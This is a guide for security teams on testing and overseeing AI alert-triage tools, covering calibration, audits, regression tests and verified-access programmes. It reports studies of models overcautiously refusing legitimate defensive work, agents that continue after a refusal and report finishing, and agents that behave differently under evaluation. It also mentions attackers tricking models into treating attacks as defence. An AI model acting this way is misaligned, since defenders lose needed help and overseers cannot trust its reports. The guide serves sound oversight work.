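Engineers and psychologists developed signal detection theory in the 1950s to study tasks such as spotting aircraft on radar. It separates two reasons a tool might miss an attack. The tool may be poor at telling attacks from harmless activity, or it may tell them apart well but require too much evidence before raising an alarm.

In the simplest version of the theory, the scores for attacks and for harmless alerts form two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations, is

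d′ = z(recall) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The tool in the earlier example of 10,000 alerts had 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, so its d′ is 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.9. Moving the threshold changes recall and false alarms together but leaves d′ the same. The table shows what happens to the 20 attacks and 9,980 harmless alerts, with the costs used above.

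| Change | Recall | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Expected misses | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 5% | 499 | 2 | $225,000 |
| Lower threshold | 95% | 10% | 998 | 1 | $150,000 |
| Much lower threshold | 99% | 27% | 2,737 | 0.2 | $157,000 |
| Better discrimination | 95% | 2% | 200 | 1 | $110,000 |

Lowering the threshold once is worthwhile, because it catches another attack for $25,000 in needless investigations. Lowering it a second time costs $87,000 and prevents an expected loss of only $80,000, so it isn't worthwhile. If analysts can check only about 500 alerts, the threshold can't be lowered at all, and the tool will catch more attacks only if it gets better at telling them from harmless activity.

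Real scores rarely follow two neat curves, so a reviewer should look at the tool's own past scores. Suppose the payroll alert scored higher than 97% of the harmless alerts from that month. A threshold low enough to catch it would have sent analysts about 300 of every 10,000 harmless alerts, including those they were already investigating. If it scored higher than only 40% of them, the SOC would have had to investigate about 6,000 of every 10,000 harmless alerts to catch it. In that case, the tool needs better evidence, different instructions or a different model. One alert can be unusual, so the reviewer should check the scores of other known attacks before deciding.

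*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* describes a simulation in which a small Gemini model closed every alert for 17 of the 39 attacks that earlier stages had detected. The researcher then raised the stated confidence the model needed to close an alert from 0.7 to 0.9, and also required other software to rate the risk below 0.9. These changes recovered 6 of the 17 attacks and added 4.6 false alarms a day.

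The other remedy was to give the model better input. A larger model, Gemini 4, kept 37% of all attacks when it received alerts from a simple scoring system, and 67% when a better-tuned system had first linked evidence about related people, machines and services. Both versions raised 3.3 false alarms a day, so the system as a whole had become better at telling attacks from harmless activity. The comparison used only one simulated world, but the difference is large enough that it is worth checking the data a model receives before checking its threshold.

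A threshold's false positive rate can also drift while the detector still separates malicious files from harmless ones well. In the same paper, a conventional malware detector trained on three months of files and tested on the next eleven continued to rank malicious files above harmless ones almost perfectly. But a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. Retraining the detector can correct this, and so can resetting the threshold on recent harmless files. A SOC that monitored only the quality of the ranking would have missed the problem.

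### Calibration and the verdict "uncertain"

The escalation rule needs a realistic value for p. A tool is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90 of every 100 verdicts at 90% confidence are correct. Researchers often measure this with the expected calibration error. They group verdicts by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If a tool is right on 80 of 100 alerts at 90% confidence and on 60 of 100 at 60%, the gaps are 10 and 0 percentage points, and the error is 5 points.

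Good calibration alone does not make a tool useful. In the example with 20 attacks among 10,000 alerts, a tool that labelled every alert "benign, 99.8% confident" would be perfectly calibrated but would miss all 20 attacks.

Many triage tools report confidence too coarsely for the escalation rule. Taken literally, "benign" at 0.9 confidence leaves a 10% chance of attack, which is 200 times the 0.05% threshold. A SOC that closes alerts at this confidence is either accepting that risk or treating 0.9 as a score rather than a probability. Treating it as a score is reasonable if someone has checked what fraction of the alerts closed at 0.9 turned out to be attacks. Without that check, the SOC doesn't know what chance of attack a 0.9 corresponds to.

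In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, every fine-tuned triage model gave a confidence of 0.9 on every alert, because all the training examples had used that number. Across three simulations, the model's verdict determined whether any alert remained for each of 25 detected attacks. One version left 15 attacks without an alert, while another, trained for longer on the same examples, left no attack without one. A rule that let the model close alerts only at a confidence of 0.9 or more could not separate the two versions. The paper recommends calculating confidence outside the model's written answer, for instance from the probability the model assigns to its verdict, and calibrating it on other alerts, but it did not test this.

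Evidence from a related security task also points to overconfidence. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) had three models write code and compared their confidence that the code was secure with whether it was. All three were systematically overconfident, and changing the temperature made little difference. The study labels insecure code "False Trust" when a model rates it at 0.8 confidence or more, because that code would pass a review that relied on confidence. A triage rule that closes alerts when the tool's confidence is high has the same weakness. However, the study's error rates do not apply to triage, because writing code is a different task from judging an alert.

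A model's internal confidence can still be informative. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) had GPT-4o answer multiple-choice questions, then gave it the option to abstain. Its confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to the answers, was a far better predictor of when it would abstain than the difficulty of the question. GPT-4o is an old model and the questions were not about security, but the result supports calculating confidence from probabilities.

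A triage tool abstains by returning "uncertain". Suppose a tool judges 1,000 alerts, including 10 attacks, and misses four. A second version returns "uncertain" on 100 of these alerts, including three of the four missed attacks. Investigating those 100 costs $5,000 and finds the three attacks. Investigating 100 alerts picked at random from those the first version closed would find 0.4 attacks on average. A reviewer can make this comparison with past cases to check whether "uncertain" verdicts identify the alerts the tool is likely to get wrong.

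The reviewer also needs to know what happens to alerts the tool marks "uncertain". If they go into a queue that nobody reads, the tool appears careful, but the result is the same as closing them.

### Finding misses among closed alerts

All these calculations depend on how many alerts about real attacks the tool closed. A SOC can estimate that number from a random sample of closed alerts, preferably checked by someone who has not seen the tool's verdict.

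Suppose the tool closed 9,000 alerts, and an analyst checks 300 of them at random and finds no attacks. If the share of attacks among closed alerts is r, the chance of finding none is about (1 − r)^300, which falls to 5% when r is about 1%. So about 90 of the 9,000 closed alerts could still have been attacks. In general, when a random sample of n alerts contains no attacks, the 95% upper limit on r is roughly 3/n.

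The limit is also twenty times the 0.05% threshold. To show that fewer than 0.05% of closures are attacks, the SOC would need a clean sample of about 6,000 alerts drawn over several months. Reviewing them at 13 minutes each would take about 1,300 hours. Few teams have that much time, so a clean audit of 300 should not reassure anyone that the threshold is right. An audit of 300 can still reveal a badly broken tool, since it would almost certainly find an attack if 3% of closures were attacks.

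A SOC can find more missed attacks with the same effort by checking a larger share of the alerts that the tool closed near its threshold. For example, it might check 200 of the 500 closures nearest the threshold and 100 of the other 8,500. If it finds two attacks in the first sample and none in the second, it can estimate that there are about five attacks among the 500. The other 8,500 are still worth sampling because the tool may have closed some attacks with high confidence, but finding no attacks in 100 checks rules out only miss rates above about 3% in that group.

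Staged attacks measure recall more directly. If the security team stages 30 attacks and the tool closes three as harmless, the estimated miss rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 26%. But staff can stage only attacks they have thought of, and a tool may do much worse on others, as the best system in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* did on attack types held back during tuning.

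Intezer, which sells an AI triage product, produced the largest recent review of alerts that SOCs usually ignore. According to The Hacker News, its 2026 report covers more than 25 million alerts from customers' systems, including low-severity and informational ones. Nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began with a low-severity or informational alert. For laptops, servers and other endpoints, the figure was nearly 2%.

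This means some attacks begin with alerts that a SOC might never open. But the 1% is a share of confirmed incidents, so it does not mean that 1% of low-severity alerts are attacks. The other 99% or so of confirmed incidents began with more serious alerts, which could equally suggest that severity ratings work quite well. To decide whether to investigate every low-severity alert, a SOC would need to know how many Intezer examined for each attack it found.

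Intezer's AI also investigated the alerts, and the company profits if SOCs conclude that they need the AI. Intezer claims the AI's verdicts are 98% accurate, which is easy to achieve when most alerts are harmless, and says fewer than 2% of alerts went to a human analyst. Any attacks the AI called benign would be missing from the count of confirmed incidents.

The report's findings on computer memory may be more useful to a reviewer. Intezer scanned the memory of machines behind 82,000 alerts and found 2,600 active infections. In 51% of these, the endpoint security software had marked the threat as "mitigated". The article does not explain how Intezer chose the 82,000 alerts, so the share of infected machines may not apply elsewhere. Still, more than 1,300 cases show that a "mitigated" label can be wrong. Software that contains a threat and closes the alert should have to check that the containment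 worked.

### How often models refuse defenders

If the tool refuses a request, it may never reach a verdict, or an analyst may have to find another way to examine malicious code during an attack, as Hugging Face's team did in July.

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B refused requests from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the 2,390 requests overall, with rates ranging from 6.6% for Llama to 19.5% for Claude.

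The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of other requests. A classifier that used a numerical representation of each request's meaning predicted refusals much better than one that used only attack words and claims of permission, so the models seemed to respond to a request's general resemblance to harmful ones and not just to particular words.

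Models refused 21.8% of requests in which students claimed permission, for example by writing "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), and 11.6% of requests without such a claim. When the researchers removed these claims, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. However, they describe rewriting the requests that models had refused. Some of those might have succeeded on a second try with no changes, just as some missed attacks are caught when a reviewer replays them. A fair comparison would also have resubmitted the requests with their original wording.

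The rates varied by task:

| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Strengthening a system's settings | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The zero for log analysis is less encouraging for alert triage than it looks, because it depends partly on how Campbell and colleagues sorted the requests. They gave each request the first matching category in a list, and log analysis came last, so a request to search a log for signs of malware would count as malware analysis. The zero applies only to log requests that mentioned none of the earlier topics, but a triage tool constantly reads logs that mention them.

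The reported refusal rates are probably too high. The researchers searched the answers for certain phrases and counted vague or partial help as refusal. One of the phrases was "could be used for", which might easily appear in a helpful explanation of malware. In a check of 200 answers, the automatic method counted 50% as refusals, while human judges counted 35%. The overall figure is hard to correct from this check because refusals were about four times as common in the sample as in the full set.

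Not every request was clearly defensive. In one example from the paper, a student who wanted to train competitors asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. A provider has good reason to hesitate over that request. The models date from 2024, and the paper does not report whether teams that met more refusals did worse in the competition.

More recent evidence suggests that refusals remain a problem. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) acknowledges that its safeguards "can also block legitimate defensive work". Neither source gives a refusal rate for ordinary defensive requests.

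Campbell and colleagues warn that refusals could do more harm in automated systems. An analyst can reword a refused request, but an agent may carry on without the answer and report that it has finished. A reviewer should check how the triage software handles refusals. If it treats a missing verdict as "benign", it will miss a real attack when the tool refuses to assess it, and the SOC's records may show only a closed alert.

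### The dispute over looser access

Critics argue that the safeguards mainly hinder people who follow the rules, because attackers can use models without safeguards while companies often have to use approved products. CNA quotes technology consultant Lukasz Olejnik as saying this creates "an asymmetric disadvantage" that will grow as open models improve. Hugging Face co-founder Clement Delangue called for all defenders to have more powerful models without restrictions.

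The providers reply that they often cannot tell defenders from attackers. A request to explain how a piece of malware stays on a machine looks the same whether the sender wants to remove it or copy it. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls cybersecurity "inherently dual use" and says the company's generally available models therefore block most cyber work. CNA reports that attackers in recent AI-enabled breaches tricked models into treating their work as legitimate defence, which is some reason for models not to rely on a user's claim to have permission.

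The escalation formula helps to show where the two sides disagree. Let q be the probability that a request comes from an attacker, H the added harm from helping one, and D the harm from refusing a defender. Refusing is the better choice when

q > D / (D + H).

Suppose helping an attacker would do $1 million of harm (H). If the provider values the harm of refusing a defender (D) at $50, the cost of annoying a customer, it will refuse any request with more than a 0.005% chance of coming from an attacker. If it instead values D at $10,000, to reflect the delay to a company under attack, the threshold rises to about 1%. Defenders bear most of the harm from that delay, so a provider may give it too little weight.

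Open models affect H, because helping an attacker adds little harm if a free model would have given the same help. Olejnik's argument is therefore strong for tasks that open models already do well, such as the log analysis at Hugging Face, but weaker for tasks where the leading closed models are much better. Attackers have put effort into tricking those closed models, which suggests that they still gain something from using them.

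A provider can also try to reduce its uncertainty about who is asking by verifying users' identities. A verified identity is better evidence than a claim in a prompt, so it can lower q for a defender without making the model more helpful to everyone else. In signal detection terms, verification improves discrimination instead of moving the threshold. Baird analyst Shrenik Kothari made a similar recommendation in comments to CNA, arguing for controlled access instead of one refusal policy for all users.

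### Verified access in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both run verified-access programmes. In April, Gold (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* that OpenAI wanted to offer vetted access at every level of government, while Anthropic favoured a small, tightly controlled group for its Mythos model. Both companies have since introduced tiers that let many more defenders apply.

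Anthropic expanded its programme on 6 October 2026. Its help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, describes three tiers. Defense Access covers security operations, incident response and malware analysis, and is open to applications from organisations and individuals. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on an organisation's systems, and Specialized Access covers high-risk testing of critical infrastructure. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though Red Team Access decisions currently take longer.

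Customers do not need approval to triage alerts with the general models, but they may need it once an investigation involves malware. A SOC could therefore use its triage tool for months and first be blocked during a serious incident, when even a two-day wait for approval would be too long. According to the help page, approved users may still be refused help with permitted work.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers. Daybreak Blue, meant for most defenders, removes the separate filters that screen cyber requests to OpenAI's general models. Daybreak Red gives access to models trained for security research and authorised attacks. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced a $1 billion commitment that includes subsidised access and training for defenders of essential services.

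OpenAI tested how often its models answered requests that resemble attacks, such as developing exploits or getting around a login, at different access tiers. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% with the usual filters and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, answered 95.0%. Removing the filters made little difference here because the general model itself still declined. After a refusal, a reviewer therefore needs to know whether a filter or the model stopped the request, since approval for Blue would fix only refusals caused by a filter.

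Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage cyber operations, with five attempts at each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that, without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. Many of the Defense Access blocks may have been intended, because that tier does not cover simulated attacks. Both companies tested attack-like work, so neither test shows how often an approved incident responder will be refused.

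Verification has drawbacks for defenders. Anthropic generally requires participants to let it retain their data, which may be difficult for a SOC whose evidence contains stolen passwords or customer records. Customers with an existing exemption can avoid this requirement for internal use. Someone who stole a verified account would also gain access to a less restricted model, so both programmes require stronger login security. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since 1 September. From 15 December, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant logins and will no longer accept long-lived access keys for Defense Access.

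If a company outsources its SOC, the provider needs separate approval from Anthropic to use the programme for customers, who receive only finished work that the provider's staff have reviewed. OpenAI's partner scheme is similar. Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (2026) lists 16 approved companies that can use the models for clients, who never get access themselves. A small company can therefore benefit without applying, but if the model refuses a request during its incident, the provider may have the only record.

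Even after approval, an administrator on Anthropic's business plans often has to assign the access to a role or workspace before analysts can use it. If a model refused to decode the payroll attacker's script, the reviewer should first check whether the SOC had applied, whether anyone had switched the access on, and whether the analyst was working in the right workspace. If so, the refusal is good evidence that the safeguards were too cautious for that request.

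## From findings to a change of model, threshold or human check

If a model refused a request because nobody had switched on the SOC's verified access, an administrator can fix that in minutes without buying anything. Other findings also point to one part of the system, and changing a different part costs money without fixing the fault.

| Part to change | Finding that points to it | How to check the change |
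|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | No sensor or log recorded the activity | Repeat the activity and look for the record |
| Retrieval | The record existed, but the tool never fetched it | Replay the alert and see whether the tool now finds the record itself |
| Instructions | The verdict changes when the reviewer removes one instruction | Replay attacks and harmless alerts with the new wording |
| Threshold | The alert scored above most harmless alerts but below the cut-off | Count the extra alerts and compare them with the analysts' time |
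| Paging rule | The tool ranked the alert high, but nobody received a notification | Send a test alert on a Sunday night |
| Display | Colleagues catch the attack from the full text but not from the screen | Show the old and new screens to different colleagues |
| Human check | Analysts had no time, or no duty, to look at the evidence | Compare the searches in tickets before and after |
| Model | The tool misjudges complete, clearly presented evidence in most replays | Compare both models on the same past alerts |

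The model comes last because a reviewer can confidently attribute the failure to it only after ruling out the other parts. If two rows fit, it makes sense to try the easier change first and test it alone.

### Elastic's gain on the same models

Elastic sells a SIEM and uses it in its own SOC. In *Inside Elastic's agentic SOC* (2026), the company reports that the AI verdicts there went from 60% correct to 92% without a change of model. At 60%, analysts had stopped reading the tool's summaries because reading a wrong paragraph took longer than triaging the alert by hand.

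The earlier agents had little to work with beyond the current alert and the logs they could search. Now ordinary software collects more context before any agent starts work. It fetches the detection rule's investigation guide, where the engineers who wrote the rule explain how to check its alerts. It looks up whether the user joined in the last 90 days, will leave in the next 90, or works in a higher-risk department. It also retrieves the past 30 days of closed cases from the same rule, including the analysts' reasons and the AI's earlier verdicts. One agent then looks for patterns in the past cases, a second investigates and gives a verdict, and a third writes the summary.

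Elastic requires analysts to pick a reason when they close a case, and it counts the AI as correct when its verdict matches that reason. The 92% is therefore a rate of agreement with analysts, and cases that both got wrong count as correct. Elastic also added a button labelled "Close Case: AI Correct", which fills in the closing notes and closes the case with one click. Disagreeing takes more work, so a hurried analyst has a reason to agree. Elastic doesn't say how much of the rise came before it added the button.

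The past cases create another risk because Elastic instructs the pattern-finding agent to treat the analysts' closures as the truth. If an analyst had wrongly closed the payroll alert as benign, the next alert from the same rule would look safer. Elastic gives the example of a rule that fired 50 times, with 48 false positives. Given that history, the tool could be too quick to close the next alert.

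Elastic doesn't publish the number of alerts or the miss rate, and it introduced the three-agent design at the same time as the extra context, so outsiders can't separate their effects. It also has a commercial interest in the result. Still, better context probably explains a good part of such a large rise, especially since Tsegai and colleagues found that agents often closed attacks after their searches returned nothing. A SOC with a disappointing tool should try giving its current model better evidence before paying for another.

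Some of the work may not need a model. In a companion article, Elastic describes using fixed queries to close obvious false positives before they reach an agent. These queries cost little to run and give repeatable results, but a badly written one will close alerts for the same attack every time, so these closures need checking too.

### Turning a missed attack into a test

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that teams without tests tend to notice problems only in live use, where fixing one failure creates others. A regression set is a collection of past cases that a team uses to test every new model or setting before using it. Turning the payroll miss into a regression test takes five steps.

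1. Store the frozen 02:21 case from the replay, with its search results. A second copy, frozen at 03:00, includes the ten-minute rhythm.
2. Write down the expected behaviour. At 02:21 the tool must look up the domain's reputation and must not close the alert, though "uncertain" is acceptable. At 03:00 it must escalate.
3. Add variants, such as a different domain, an irregular interval, or a server instead of a laptop.
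4. Add harmless look-alikes, such as a real video-calling program that contacts a new domain every ten minutes.
5. Give some of the cases to someone outside the team that tunes the tool, and keep them hidden from that team.

The first step needs care because some kinds of replay don't test the model. *Chronicle* (2026) describes turning recorded agent failures into tests by running new code for selected steps and reusing the recorded answers for the rest. On six recorded failures, replaying everything from the record gave identical results 20 times out of 20. But a full replay never calls the model, so it can't show what a new model would do. To compare models, a SOC has to run each one live on the frozen case.

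A person should write the expected behaviour. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) examined what happens when developers accept machine-written tests unchecked. The researchers put 60,780 faults into 145 past software changes and had LLMs write tests for them. The tests treated the faulty behaviour as correct for between 8.4% and 16.9% of the faults, more often than they revealed a fault. The study concerns ordinary software, but the same mistake is easy to make in triage. If a script copies the tool's old verdicts into the regression set, the payroll case will be entered as "benign", and a better model will fail the test.

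*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a test set after any change to the model, its instructions, its retrieval method or its source documents. The test checks for new errors or broken rules, so the outputs need not match word for word. A SOC should also rerun its test set after changing log formats, because a renamed field can make a search return no results.

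The test set needs many cases that the tool already handles correctly. *Pioneer Agent* (2026), a paper on improving small models in live use, makes this part 30% to 100% as large as the set of failures. For a SOC with ten known misses, that means three to ten correct cases, which is too few. If a change makes 5% of previously correct verdicts wrong, a set of ten correct cases has a 60% chance of revealing no errors (0.95^10). With 60 cases, the chance falls to about 5%. Such a change could add about 500 false alarms to every 10,000 alerts.

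### Fitting the system to the last attack

After the payroll incident, someone may add the instruction "treat new video-calling software as suspicious". The tool will then pass a test on the frozen case, but it will miss a similar attack that uses a fake PDF reader. It will also flag colleagues who installed a real video-calling program, and analysts will spend time investigating them. Testing the change on variants of the attack and on harmless look-alikes reveals both problems.

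Even without a bad instruction, chance can make a tool score higher on the visible cases than it will in live use. Suppose a team tries ten versions of the instructions on 30 visible cases, and each version has a 70% chance of getting any case right. If the results are independent, the best of the ten will score about 82% on average. The team will choose that version and expect 82% in live use, but it will still be right only 70% of the time. Testing the chosen version on a hidden set of cases avoids this bias because the team didn't use those cases to choose it.

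Each time people see results from the hidden test cases, they adjust the tool in response, so those cases become a less reliable test. The person who holds the hidden cases should report only the totals, and add cases from new incidents as old ones become known. If a small SOC has too few attacks to hide many of them, it can use staged attacks or swap cleaned-up cases with another organisation.

### Comparing two models on 200 past alerts

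General rankings are a poor basis for choosing a model. SentinelOne argues that excelling at coding and mathematics helps models little on security tasks. In the threat-hunting test by Chona and colleagues, the leading model passed in only 5 of 13 categories of attacker behaviour, although current models do well on security question-and-answer tests. Newer versions can also be worse at a particular job. Security Today's *First LLM Benchmark Provides Vendors and SOC Teams Needed Guidance* (2025) described a benchmark in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes beat its successors, 3.7 and 4.0. All three models are now old, but the result is a reason to test an upgrade before accepting it.

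Elastic's *Benchmarking the Agentic SOC* describes a careful way to compare models. Elastic changes only the model and keeps the agent, tools, data and requests the same. It removes the models' names before grading and checks which tools each model called. A plausible answer without the necessary tool calls scores at most 6 out of 10. Elastic found that the ranking changed with the task, so a model that reasons well in an open-ended hunt may be mediocre at following a response procedure. However, all 21 requests in the agent test concern one real attack, so the scores provide little evidence about false alarms, and a SOC still needs to test models on its own alerts.

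Suppose a security team runs the old and new models on 200 past alerts, 40 from attacks and 160 harmless. The old model misclassifies 20 of them. The new model gets 9 of those 20 right but misclassifies 2 alerts that the old model got right, so it makes 13 errors in total. Accuracy rises from 90% to 93.5%.

The 189 alerts on which both models were right or both were wrong don't help to decide between them. If the models were equally good, each of the other 11 alerts would be as likely to favour one as the other, like 11 tosses of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 9 to 2, in either direction, is

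p = 2 × (55 + 11 + 1) / 2^11 = 134 / 2,048 ≈ 0.07.

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get 9, 10 or 11 heads. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. A p of 0.07 is suggestive, but equally good models would produce a gap at least this large about one time in fifteen. One more correction (10 to 2) would lower p to 0.04, so it would be silly to buy the model at 0.04 and reject it at 0.07. Testing on 400 alerts would help more. If the same pattern held, the split would be 18 to 4 and p would be about 0.004.

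The test also gives all errors equal weight. The table shows two ways the same 9 and 2 could arise and applies each to the earlier example of 10,000 alerts with 20 attacks. Each false alarm costs $50 and each miss costs $100,000.

| | New model removes 9 false alarms, adds 2 misses | New model removes 9 misses, adds 2 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Change in misses | 1 more | 4.5 fewer |
| Change in false alarms | 561 fewer | 125 more |
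| Change in cost | $72,000 more | $444,000 less |

In the left-hand column, the new model is more accurate but probably a bad purchase. Two errors are too few to be sure, so the reviewer should replay those two attacks perhaps 20 times on each model. If the old model nearly always catches them and the new one nearly always misses them, the new model is worse on those alerts, and the reviewer can then look for what they have in common.

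*CASPER* (2026), a paper on testing LLM systems, similarly notes that a total for the whole set can hide a group of cases that got worse. If both new misses involve stolen logins, the SOC could use the new model for everything except login alerts, which could stay with the old model or go to an analyst by a fixed rule. The SOC should also run the old model twice on the 200 alerts and compare the results. If the two runs differ on eight or ten alerts, some of the 11 differences are probably noise.

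### Replay, parallel running and limited authority

A model that does well on past alerts should next run alongside the existing tool on live ones, without authority to close anything. Analysts shouldn't see its verdicts, because they would influence the decisions used to judge the model. Parallel running can reveal problems that tests on past alerts miss, such as slow answers or searches that time out on a busy morning. It is also useful because LLM-based agents may behave differently while someone is evaluating them, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies in the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand helped write.

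Running the new model alongside the old one gives only weak evidence of how many attacks it misses. If 20 attacks arrive in a month and the new model flags all of them, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%. The SOC can add staged attacks to the trial, and someone should investigate the alerts on which the two models disagree.

In the next stage, the organisation gives the model authority over a few kinds of alert where mistakes do limited harm. The agencies say organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give them broad access. But in Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act*, a writer from the AI security vendor Exaforce describes a growing number of customers who let AI take response actions. These customers start with recommendations and widen the tool's authority as its record improves.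 The article reports that Exaforce cut one customer's average investigation time by 95%, but gives no count of missed attacks.

The agencies' rule is the better guide to what a tool may do unattended, but it is harder to follow as a limit on what the tool may read, because security logs are nearly always sensitive. A team can widen the tool's authority one alert type at a time and still follow the rule if the record includes checks of closed alerts, not just speed and analysts' approval.

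The Exaforce article also suggests questions for buyers, including what the system does when evidence conflicts or a data source is missing. Before letting the tool close alerts alone, a SOC can test how it handles missing data by removing the login records from a few regression cases. If the tool still confidently labels those cases "benign", it isn't ready to close such alerts without human review.

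The team should write down the conditions for going back before the new tool goes live, when nobody has yet staked a reputation on it. They might include any of these:

- A check of closed alerts finds an attack that the old version catches in most replays.
- The tool closes far more alerts than usual. If it normally closes about 400 of 500 a day, a day with 450 deserves a look even if no attack has surfaced.
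- Refusals and errors leave more than an agreed share of alerts without a verdict.
- A log source fails, and the tool keeps closing alerts that depend on it.

Rolling back can mean removing the tool's authority but still running it in parallel so the team can keep collecting evidence. It also requires a working older version. Microsoft could undo its mail-filter error because it still had one. A SOC should keep the old instructions, settings and access until the new tool has done a few months of ordinary work.

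### When the vendor changes the model

A hosted model can change without any decision by the SOC. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) explains that providers may change their software or hardware to improve performance, or change the model to block new forms of misuse. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) studies providers that secretly substitute a different model, for instance to save money. Customers find this hard to prove because a dishonest provider could recognise test questions and answer those with the advertised model.

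Researchers have developed several tests that customers can run to detect changes to a model. One records the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words and can detect a change as small as a single step of further training. It works only if the provider discloses those probabilities, which only 23% of the services that the researchers could reach through one large gateway did. *You've Changed* (2025) uses only the text, comparing the linguistic features of answers collected at different times. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) aims to make such checks cheap enough to run often.

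These tests detect a change but don't show whether triage got better or worse, so a SOC should also run a small part of its regression set every week. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate will raise two or three false alarms a year by chance, so the SOC should repeat the test before any rollback.

A vendor's testing is not a substitute for a company's own. According to a summary on the news aggregator daily.dev, Anthropic released three changes within six weeks that made its coding tool, Claude Code, worse, and its internal tests missed them. This account is second-hand and concerns programming, but a vendor with thousands of customers is even less likely to notice its model getting worse at one company's payroll alerts.

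A buyer can reduce the problem through the contract. Reasonable requests include:

- the exact model version in every log entry, and a record of changes to the vendor's instructions and search settings;
- advance notice of changes, including changes to safety filters, and a period in which both versions are available;
- full decision records, kept for longer than an intrusion is likely to stay hidden;
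- a right to run tests, and help from the vendor in reviewing a missed attack;
- a written account of what the product does after a refusal or a failed search.

A small customer may not get all of this. The version number and the notice are worth pressing for first, because they let the SOC run its own tests at the right time.

### Hosted and self-run models

A SOC can avoid silent updates by running an open-weight model on its own machines. Whether this is worthwhile depends mostly on how well the model does the SOC's own work. The two small open-weight models that Tsegai and colleagues tested performed very differently, so a SOC can infer little about a model's ability from the fact that it is open-weight.

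Refusals by hosted models can be a reason for a SOC to run its own model, as they were at Hugging Face. A SOC may also be able to reduce those refusals. In their competition study, Campbell and colleagues found that among requests with attack words, models refused 50.0% of those that claimed permission and 28.7% of those that didn't. They suspect that telling an agent it is "authorized" to analyse threats could likewise make it refuse more often. The models they studied date from 2024, but a SOC can test its own instructions with and without such a sentence in an afternoon.

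Running the model in-house also keeps evidence there, including any working passwords in the attack logs.

Whether a self-run model is cheaper depends on the volume of alerts. AIDA cost 11 cents per alert, or $1,100 a month for 10,000 alerts. If a suitable server and the staff time to run it cost $8,000 a month, the self-run model becomes cheaper only above about 73,000 alerts a month. Hardware needs are uncertain. One reader commenting on Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether a smaller model would be enough for organisations without a large server. Another replied that four desktop-sized machines could run GLM-5.2, but gave no test results.

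Open-weight models have weaknesses that matter in a crisis. The SOC has to patch and protect the server on its own, with no vendor to call if it fails at night. An intruder who gets into the server gains a model that may refuse very few requests. If the server is on the company network, the same attack that makes the SOC need the model could also cut off access to it.

For most organisations, it is probably sensible to use a hosted model for daily triage and keep a self-run model in reserve. Hugging Face advises defenders to have the reserve "vetted and ready before an incident". To vet the model, the team can give it the logs of an old incident, with the attack commands left in, and compare the timeline it produces with the known one. The team should also record refusals, errors and the time taken, and make sure at least two people can start the model from a network separate from the company's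 own. Repeating the exercise twice a year would catch problems such as an expired login or a full disk.

### Whether organisations carry out the changes

A finding is useful only if someone acts on it. *Learning From Lessons Learned* (2024), a preliminary study of incident reports, found that only 29 of 50 lessons had any action attached. Actions for some of the other 21 may have been recorded elsewhere.

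The best figures on how often teams complete the tasks that come out of incident reviews are from software outages. Pope and Sillito (2026), in *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution*, followed ten years of work at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia. Of 810 such tasks, engineers completed 72.6% and abandoned 10.9%, and the rest were still open. Other tasks had a lower completion rate, 61.6%, largely because more of them were duplicates or invalid.

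Half of the completed review tasks took more than 68 days, compared with 29 days for other work, and a quarter took more than 447 days. Engineers gave review tasks higher priority on average, but priority had no clear relation to how long a task stayed open. Some tasks needed further investigation, and others got lost because nobody clearly owned them. The completion rate excludes the 30% of action items in the reports that linked to no task or code change.

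More than half of the code changes resulting from Wikimedia's incidents went to the repository that holds server settings. The changes were small, with a median of six lines, and most often concerned monitoring, alerting, logs or a database. These incidents were outages, not attacks, but the findings fit a SOC that needs a new log source or paging rule more than a new model.

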